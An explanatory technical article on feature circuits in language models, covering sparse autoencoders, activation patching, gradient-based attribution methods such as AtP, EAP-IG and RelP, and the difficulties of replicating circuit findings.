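# Feature circuits in language models: how attribution finds them, and what happens when others try to replicate them

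## What a circuit claims and what it means to replicate one

A feature circuit is a graph that researchers draw to explain why a language model produced a particular output. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each seem to represent one human-readable concept. Its edges show which features affected which others. Feature circuits come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into parts people can understand. Anyone who publishes a circuit makes several claims at once, and some can be wrong even if others are right.

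### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Much circuit work follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and runs through all the layers. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the original encoding plus all earlier outputs. An early layer can therefore affect a late one directly, which is why circuit graphs have edges that skip layers.

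Attention heads move information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. Each passes the token's stream through a large bank of simple units called neurons and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

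### From neurons to features

Most neurons are hard to interpret, although they seem like natural nodes for a circuit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work when only a few concepts are active at a time.

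A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one place in the model and computes a long list of feature activations $f_i$, nearly all of them zero. Then it rebuilds the vector from the few that are left:

$$\mathbf{x} = \text{decode}(f) + \text{error} = \Big(\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}\Big) + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

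Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and the error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the dictionary of features fails to rebuild. Writing $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the rebuilt vector, training minimises

$$\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Nothing in this objective refers to human concepts or to the model's output, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the features are readable and whether the model uses them. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in their main run. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.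 At about the same time, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the same technique to residual-stream, MLP and attention activations.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the interpretability of units from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. The features scored clearly higher, but their average was still only near the middle of the scale, and the raters were all machine-learning researchers from one alignment-focused Slack channel.

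Marks and colleagues report that the error term accounts for 1–15% of the variance in their dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open model, though their table lists one attention dictionary at 17%. They keep the errors in the circuit as nodes, so that the features and errors together add up to exactly what the model computed. But an error node has no human-readable meaning, so the explanation is incomplete wherever a circuit runs through one.

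### Testing whether a unit matters

Marks and colleagues illustrate the basic test with a choice of verb. After "The teacher" a model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". To study this, researchers first pick a metric, the single number that the circuit is meant to explain. A natural one here is

$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

which should be negative for the singular and positive for the plural.

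Activation patching then works as follows. Run the model on "The teachers" and store the activation of one unit. Run it on "The teacher", but overwrite that unit with the stored value and let everything downstream recompute. The change in $m$ is the unit's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose $m$ is −3 in the singular run and +3 in the plural run, and patching one feature in the singular run raises $m$ to −1. Patching that feature alone produces a third of the difference between the runs. But the effects of separate units don't necessarily add up to the full difference, because units interact and can substitute for one another.

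Ablation removes a unit's contribution, and there are three common ways to do it. The crudest is to set the activation to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this noisy and noted that zero is arbitrary, since later parts of the model may rely on the unit's usual value. They used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with the unit's average over a reference set of prompts. In the teacher example, averaging over singular and plural sentences removes the information about whether the noun is singular or plural but keeps the information that a noun is there. The third way is to insert the unit's value from another input, as in patching. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) preferred this, arguing that zeros and averages both push the model too far from activations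 it can actually have.

To test a whole circuit, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. Faithfulness is the share of the metric that survives. Marks and colleagues define it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's average score, $m(C)$ the score with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $m(\emptyset)$ the score with every node ablated. If the full model favours the correct verb by 3, the fully ablated model by 0 and the circuit by 2.4, faithfulness is 0.8. The value can also exceed 1, when the circuit leaves out units that work against the right answer.

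Necessity comes from the opposite experiment: ablate the circuit and keep the rest. Removing any large set of units damages a model, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the damage with that from a random set of the same size and the same mix of unit types, drawn from outside the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing ablated})}$$

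If a model gets 90% of answers right, 80% with the random set ablated and 35% with the circuit ablated, the circuit's necessity is 0.5. A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still have low necessity, because the model may have a second, redundant route to the answer that keeps accuracy almost unchanged when the circuit is ablated.

### Circuits before features

The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, and it predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the logits and found a circuit whose nodes are 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John",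 and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

The metric was the logit difference between the two names, which averages 3.56 in the full model. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it recovered 87%. Unlike the faithfulness formula above, this calculation does not subtract the score of an empty circuit. The researchers left the MLP layers intact, and removing all of those after the first layer makes the model fail the task, so the 26 heads are not sufficient on their own.

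Two of their findings make the 87% harder to interpret. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as "backup" heads. They also found that a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that make the right answer less likely, was about as faithful as the full one, so a high faithfulness score does not single out one circuit as the right one.

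All of this took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues saw a common workflow in such studies. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, then patch repeatedly until only the important connections remain. Their algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching. It starts with the full graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the original ones. If the substitution increases that distance by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

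On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI it returned nine heads, all from the known 26, but missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. Its agreement with the hand-found IOI circuit also depended on the set-up. Measured as an area under a curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, agreement was 0.87 in the preferred configuration, 0.59 when ACDC optimised the logit difference instead, and 0.54 when it patched with zeros. The hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge, but that does not explain why the score varies so much with the metric.

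ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. One IOI run on a coarse version of the graph took 8 minutes on a single A100 GPU, and runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. This becomes impractical with finer units because there are so many more of them. The models that Li and Subramani study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Feature dictionaries are larger still. Marks and colleagues train theirs with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, which for Pythia-70M means 32,768 features per dictionary and over 600,000 across the model's nineteen dictionaries. Most of these features are inactive on any one prompt, which saves some work, but a circuit for a task has to cover many prompts, and its edges run between pairs of features. Feature circuits became practical only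 with gradient estimates, which score all units at once.

### Reproduction, replication and four separate claims

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely, but for circuits it matters whether someone reruns the same code on the same data (reproduction) or applies the same method with a new model, dataset or implementation (replication). A failed reproduction usually has a mundane cause, such as a bug or an unreported setting. A failed replication is harder to interpret, since the original result may be wrong, the new model may work differently, or the new implementation may be faulty. Replicating a feature circuit in a new model also requires new dictionaries. Their features share no labels with the old ones, so the replicator has to decide what counts as the same feature.

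Either exercise can bear on four different claims.

The weakest form of replication is getting the reported number again, and even this requires measuring the same thing. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test bed, reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of prompts right, whereas Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. The figures probably do not conflict, because Wang and colleagues checked only whether the right name scored above the wrong one, while the later figure presumably requires the right name to beat every other token.

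A further claim is that the units matter causally, meaning that intervening on them changes the behaviour more than intervening on a random set of units would. Rerunning the code cannot test this if the original experiment did not include a random set for comparison.

A further claim is that the same circuit recurs on other prompts for the task or in other models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the names at all. Li and Subramani found that components can recur without being causally important. On a Boolean logic task, much the same heads and MLP blocks appeared across examples, yet ablating them hurt performance little more than ablating a random set. Circuits of individual neurons showed roughly the opposite pattern on most tasks, overlapping less between examples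 but hurting performance much more than a random set when ablated.

The most demanding claim is that the circuit explains the behaviour. An explanation ought to predict something that wasn't used to build it, and it ought to leave out little that matters. Wang and colleagues tested both. On their account, GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating the other name as well should make it err. When they did this, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that repeated the subject's name once more gave 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of those sentences without the circuit. For the second test, they knocked out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed a whole class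 at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model diverge by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

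## How gradients estimate the effect of changing a feature

Patching very fine units one by one would take an enormous number of runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on one 1,024-token prompt, because each neuron counts once per token. Gradient methods need only a handful of runs but introduce some error. The size of the error depends on the method and on the part of the model.

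### Attribution patching

Take the clean run and treat the metric $m$ as a function of one unit's activation $a$, with everything downstream recomputed. Close to the clean value, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates this function by a straight line:

$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) \approx m(a_{\text{clean}}) + \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Subtracting $m(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides leaves an estimate of the indirect effect, which is the attribution patching formula:

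$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{AtP}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Both factors are single numbers for a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, but for an attention head or a whole layer they are vectors, and the estimate is their dot product. Suppose a plural-noun feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and the gradient of $m$ with respect to it is 0.6 on the singular prompt. The estimated effect is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If actually patching the feature moves $m$ from −3 to −1, the true effect is 2, so the estimate is 20% too high.

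For each pair of prompts, the method runs one forward pass on each prompt to store the activations, and one backward pass from the metric through the clean run. The backward pass computes the gradient for every unit at once, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of units. Exact patching needs an additional forward pass for each unit.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed attribution patching in a 2022 article of that name. Kramár and colleagues point out that similar formulas were already used to prune neural networks. They recommend using the estimates as a filter, ranking all units by estimated effect and then actually patching the top ones. This catches false positives, because a unit with an inflated score has little effect when patched. But it misses units that matter and score near zero, because they are never patched. Most of the later methods try to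 reduce these false negatives.

### When the gradient at one point misleads

A small example shows how the straight line fails. Let the metric depend on one activation through a threshold:

$$m(a) = \max(0,\ a - 1)$$

with a clean value of 3 and a patched value of 0. The metric falls from 2 to 0, so the true effect is −2. At the clean point the slope is 1, and attribution patching gives 1 × (0 − 3) = −3. The straight line continues below the threshold, where the real function has gone flat. Taking the gradient at the patched point instead gives a slope of 0 and an estimate of 0, which is a false negative.

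Integrated gradients (IG) corrects this by averaging the slope along the path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs. From 3 to 0, the slope is 1 for the first two thirds of the path and 0 for the last third, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 2/3 × (−3) = −2. This is exact because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope times the length of the step always equals the total change.

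In practice researchers average over a finite number of points $N$. Marks and colleagues, who apply the method to sparse autoencoder features, use ten points and start from the patched value:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{IG}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m\Big|_{a_{\text{patch}} + \frac{k}{N}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{patch}})}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

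In the example the ten points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. Six of them lie above the threshold, so the average slope is 0.6 and the estimate −1.8. The missing 0.2 is discretisation error. Starting from the clean value would put seven points above the threshold and give −2.1, and a hundred points from the patched end give −1.98. (The formula as Marks and colleagues print it lacks the factor $1/N$. Taken literally it would give −18, so this is presumably a slip, but anyone who reimplements the method and reuses its thresholds should check.)

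The extra accuracy requires more than ten times as much compute. Moving one unit along its path changes all the units downstream of it, so units at different depths need separate passes. The added compute therefore grows with the number of steps times the depth of the computation. Marks and colleagues could run this many passes because their models were small.

### Scoring edges: EAP and EAP-IG

A circuit needs edges as well as nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). The input to a later component $d$ is the sum of the outputs before it, so patching only the edge from $u$ to $d$ changes $d$'s input by exactly the change in $u$'s output. The estimated effect is

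$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{u \to d} = (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{\text{in}(d)}\, m$$

EAP computes this score for every edge, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. Unlike ACDC, it needs only one backward pass to score all the edges.

EAP can't use the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC, the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is patched, so its gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

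They judged EAP by whether it recovered circuits that people had found by hand. This turned out to be a poor test, because a circuit can evidently contain nearly all the right nodes and still fail to do the task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for completing a date range with a later year reached 51%.

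Their own method, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average, to deal with units whose gradient happens to be near zero at the clean point. Unlike the version that Marks and colleagues use, it moves the whole input. If $z_{\text{clean}}$ and $z_{\text{patch}}$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, the score for a component is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{EAP-IG}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m\Big|_{\text{input} = z_{\text{patch}} + \frac{k}{N}(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{patch}})}$$

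and the edge version uses the gradient at the receiving component's input. Hanna and colleagues recommend five steps. Since one sweep through the inputs serves all components at once, five backward passes are enough for the whole model. The drawback is that everything else in the model moves along with the component being scored. The guarantee that the average slope gives the exact effect no longer holds for that component, and more steps won't restore it.

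Their results on subject-verb agreement fit less well with the idea that a better approximation of patching gives a better circuit. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit shared more nodes and edges with the circuit from true activation patching than the EAP-IG circuit did. Yet its faithfulness was poor, while that of the other two circuits was good. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP had missed one crucial edge, from the input embeddings into the first MLP layer. If so, average agreement with patching is a poor guide to a circuit's faithfulness, because leaving out a single important edge can break the circuit.

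### Saturated attention and cancelling effects: AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues found two causes of false negatives. The first is saturation in attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. When only one key varies, its token's weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose a score of 6 gives a token a weight of 0.998, and the patched key lowers the score to −6. The weight falls by 0.995, to almost zero. But the slope at the clean point is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate for this 12-point drop in score is a fall of 0.03.

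Their repair, the QK fix, computes this step exactly. It recalculates the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the weights onward:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{QK}} = (A_{\text{patch}} - A_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_A m$$

where $A$ stands for the attention weights. For all queries and keys together this adds less computation than two forward passes.

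The second cause is cancellation. A unit can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% makes it −9.9 and shrinks the estimated total to 0.1. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect reduces the cancellation, so the unit's effect shows up in the average. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if some intermediate results are reused.

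The evidence that cancellation causes these false negatives is thin. Kramár and colleagues examined the three worst false negatives among neurons that GradDrop corrected. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as cancellation would produce, compared with a median of 0.77 times among neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect.

AtP\* is attribution patching with both fixes. The researchers tested it on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the units with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, such as patching units in blocks or in random subsets, and AtP\* improved on it. In the case they plot for attention, most of the gain came from the QK fix. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation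 tends to be specific to one prompt pair. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons on a distribution of prompts.

These tests assess how well the estimates rank units by effect size. Kramár and colleagues say they have no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones, and they did not measure how common false positives are. Tests of ranking suit their two-stage procedure, but they offer less support for skipping the second stage and building a circuit from the estimates alone, especially with a fixed cut-off on effect size. To check what the ranking has missed, they also propose patching random subsets of the low-ranked units and using the results to put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

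### Changing the backward pass: RelP

Both Nanda and Marks and colleagues found attribution patching unreliable in the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, address this by changing how the gradient is computed. Relevance patching keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for explaining a network's output:

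$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{RelP}} = \rho \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

LRP starts from the output and passes a quantity called relevance back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs. The rules are designed to keep total relevance constant from layer to layer. To implement LRP, a researcher leaves the forward pass unchanged and treats certain quantities as constants in the backward pass. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

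Before each component reads the residual stream, the model normalises the stream's vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. One of RelP's rules treats this divisor as a constant when computing gradients. Suppose the clean and patched vectors have equal length and are at right angles. Patching then replaces the old direction with the new one in the normalised output. But scaling the old vector doesn't change the normalised output, so the gradient along the old direction is zero, and the linear estimate adds the new direction without removing the old one. Holding the divisor constant makes the estimate for this step exact in this example. Nanda had already recommended this change for attribution patching of large units, so some of RelP's advantage over the plain method may come from this rule alone.

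Another rule halves gradients in gated MLPs, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the same input. If the two quantities are 3 and 4, their product is 12, and setting both to zero removes 12. The gradient estimate adds 4 × 3 for the first quantity and 3 × 4 for the second, which makes 24, so halving it gives the correct total of 12.

For smooth activation functions, RelP replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. The SiLU function, common in recent models, has a minimum of about −0.28 at an input of −1.28. The slope there is zero, so attribution patching would estimate that changing the input has no effect. The ratio is 0.22, so for a patch that moves the input to 0, RelP correctly estimates that the output rises by 0.22 × 1.28 = 0.28. In the threshold example above, the ratio at the clean point is 1, the same as the slope, so RelP gives the same wrong estimate of −3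 as attribution patching.

The last rule freezes the attention weights, so a head becomes a fixed weighted sum of what it reads from each token. This avoids the saturated softmax, but it also misses any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. The QK fix in AtP\* instead calculates the change in attention exactly. Freezing the weights could matter for indirect object identification, where part of the known circuit steers later heads away from the repeated name.

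Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule but did not use it in their experiments. Li and Subramani used it and also patched in the other direction, from the clean prompt into the corrupted one. The two papers therefore use the name RelP for different procedures, and the first paper's accuracy figures may not apply to the second's procedure.

Those figures come from 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification in eight models. The researchers actually patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, then correlated the results with each estimate. The table shows the correlations for five of the models, rounded to two decimals, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell.

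| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP correlates better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception is attention in GPT-2 small, where both methods do well. The gains on MLP outputs are striking, but a correlation over a few large units can depend heavily on one of them, and the first MLP layer is a likely candidate in GPT-2. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1.

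The last row is more worrying. RelP's correlations are between 0.92 and 0.98 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, but between 0.55 and 0.62 in the 7-billion version. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the 7-billion-parameter model is the largest in the test and is still small by current standards.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with ten-step integrated gradients on sparse feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and found that RelP achieved about the same faithfulness with a fraction of the computation.

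### A common benchmark

All these results come from tests that each team designed for itself. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same tests. In its circuit localization track, entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the resulting curve. A method therefore scores higher if it recovers the behaviour with fewer components, and researchers don't have to agree on the right size for a circuit. Entrants develop their methods on a public test set, and the leaderboard ranks them by their results on a private one.

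The benchmark scores whole circuits, so it does not check whether the estimate for any single unit is accurate. That seems sensible given the subject-verb result of Hanna and colleagues, though a faithfulness score does not test necessity.

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), two strategies did particularly well at finding circuits. These were ensembling, which combines several sets of scores, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. Both reduce noise in the scores, which suggests that noise is a large part of why these methods still fall short of finding good circuits. Ensembling also helps most when the combined scores have different errors, and Li and Subramani found that two gradient methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often select different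 components for the same task.

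## The sparse feature circuits method of 2024

Marks and colleagues used gradient estimates to find circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Their preprint of March 2024 covered only Pythia-70M, which has six layers. The version they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 adds Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 26 layers. The user supplies a model, a set of dictionaries, some text and a metric, and the algorithm returns a graph with a score on every node and edge. The user doesn't have to guess in advance how the model does the task, but someone has to inspect the features afterwards and decide what each one stands for.

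### Adding features and errors to the computation

For Pythia-70M, the researchers trained one dictionary for the token embeddings and three for each layer, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For Gemma-2-2B, they used Gemma Scope, a published collection with 16,384 features per dictionary. They took three dictionaries per layer, for a total of 78 dictionaries and about 1.3 million features. They left out the embeddings because the only dictionary for those was experimental.

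During a forward pass, the algorithm writes the activation at each of these places as the sum of its features, a constant offset and an error term, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Each feature activation is then a separate variable with its own gradient. A node is one feature or one error term at one token position. A feature node holds a single number, while an error node holds a vector, which has 512 entries in Pythia-70M.

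A straightforward implementation gives every feature a gradient of zero. The error is the original activation minus the rebuilt one, so a small increase in a feature raises the rebuilt activation and lowers the error by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant in the backward pass. Gradients can then reach earlier layers only through the dictionary, which loses part of the signal, so they also copy the gradient at the rebuilt activation directly to the original activation. Anyone who reimplements the method needs both steps. Omitting the second is presumably harder to notice than omitting the first, because it would produce wrong scores that look reasonable instead of zeros.

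### Scoring nodes on pairs or on single texts

The paired variant uses prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric is the difference in log-probability between the singular and plural verb forms, which equals the difference between their logits because the normalising term cancels. Each node's score is its indirect effect, which Marks and colleagues estimate with ten-step integrated gradients. In the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, these estimates were clearly closer to the exact patching results than those from plain attribution patching, based on 30 inputs from one agreement task.

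In this variant, a feature with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much it affects the model's output. For example, a feature that makes verbs of any kind more likely after a noun won't appear in the circuit. The circuit therefore shows which features make "are" more likely than "is", but omits those that make both words likely.

Many texts have no natural counterpart to patch from. For these, there is a single-input variant, which sets each node to zero and measures the effect on

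$$m = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the correct next token. Suppose a feature has activation 4 and the average gradient of $m$ with respect to it is −0.3. The estimated effect of removing it is −0.3 × (0 − 4) = 1.2, so the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 3.3. A positive score therefore means that the feature supports the right answer. The later attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2 small used this variant.

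The two variants can give quite different circuits for the same behaviour. With single inputs, any active feature can receive a score, including features for the topic or general grammar of the text, so the circuit covers more of what contributes to the prediction but is less specific to one choice. Zero is also a more natural value for sparse features than for error vectors. A sparse feature is off on most tokens, so setting it to zero resembles a normal state of the model, but an error vector is rarely zero, and removing one may push the activation to a value the model never produces.

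### Combining examples and setting thresholds

A circuit for a task has to combine scores from many examples. When the examples follow a template, so that the subject is always at the same position, Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over the examples separately at each position. A plural feature on the subject and the same feature on a later noun therefore count as two nodes.

In ordinary text, token positions don't match from one text to the next, so the method adds up a feature's effects over all the tokens of each text and then averages these sums over texts. If a feature has effects of 0.3 and 0.1 at two tokens of one text and 0.2 at one token of another, the sums are 0.4 and 0.2, and its score is 0.3. Each feature then appears only once in the graph. This makes the graph smaller, but it no longer shows where in the text a feature acts or how information moves from one token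 to another. Opposite effects at different tokens can also cancel out.

The algorithm keeps every node whose average effect exceeds a threshold $T_N$ in absolute value, including features that push the model towards the wrong answer. It prunes edges the same way, with a threshold $T_E$. Both thresholds are in the units of the metric, and the researchers chose them by hand to keep the published graphs small enough to annotate. Across the agreement tasks, $T_N$ ranges from 0.073 to 0.5, and $T_E$ is about a tenth of $T_N$. No rule determines the right values, and a replicator using another model or metric can't simply copy these.

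### Scoring edges without counting paths twice

An edge between two features should represent only the direct influence of one on the other. Suppose A is a feature in the residual stream after one layer, C is a feature in the residual stream after the next layer, and B is a feature in the MLP layer between them. Raising A by one unit raises B by 2 and C by 5 in total. Each unit of B raises C by 1.5, so 2 × 1.5 = 3 of the 5 units pass through B. If the edge from A to C had a weight of 5, the graph would count those 3 units twice, once on the direct edge and once on the path through B, and A's influence on C would seem to be 8. The direct edge should therefore have a weight of 5 − 3 = 2.

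To express this as an effect on the metric, the algorithm multiplies the direct slope by the change in A and by the gradient of the metric with respect to C:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{A \to C} = \nabla_C\, m \cdot \left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial A}\right)_{\text{direct}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

If A changes by 4 between the prompts and each unit of C raises the metric by 0.1, the edge scores 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8.

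In the preprint, Marks and colleagues computed the direct slope by subtraction, as in the example. In the conference version, they held all nodes between A and C constant during the backward pass, which blocks the indirect paths. For Pythia, the two methods should give the same result, because attention and MLP run in parallel within each layer. In a model where the MLP takes the attention output as input, such as Gemma 2, some paths run from A through attention and then the MLP to C. Subtracting once for each intermediate node would remove such a path twice, so the later formula is safer to reimplement.

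Edges that end in an error node need another method because the node is a vector. Calculating them directly for Pythia-70M would take 512 backward passes, one per entry. The researchers instead use two passes, first computing the gradient of the metric with respect to the error, then holding that gradient fixed and backpropagating its dot product with the error.

The edges have weaker support than the nodes. The printed formula for edge scores uses gradients only at the clean point, without the ten-step average, so the scores can have all the faults of plain attribution patching. The faithfulness test ablates nodes but keeps every connection among the remaining ones, so a circuit with the right nodes and the wrong edges would get the same score as one with both right. This is a serious gap because, without the edges, a list of important features doesn't explain how the model gets its answer.

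### Subject-verb agreement in two models

Marks and colleagues tested the paired variant on four kinds of sentence, adapted from a 2021 dataset by Finlayson and colleagues. The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural.

| Structure | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
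| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

In the last two structures, another noun comes between the subject and its verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would often choose the wrong verb form.

The researchers varied the node threshold to get circuits of many sizes, then measured their faithfulness on held-out pairs, using mean ablation with a separate average for each token position. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm on neurons. Small feature circuits were far more faithful than small neuron circuits. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to recover half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons.

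Some of that advantage comes from the error nodes. One error node in Pythia-70M can carry as much information as 512 neurons, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They therefore plotted two more curves, one for circuits without any error nodes and one for circuits whose only error nodes are in the residual stream. Removing the attention and MLP errors did moderate damage. Removing the residual-stream errors too severely disrupted the model and limited faithfulness even when more features were added.

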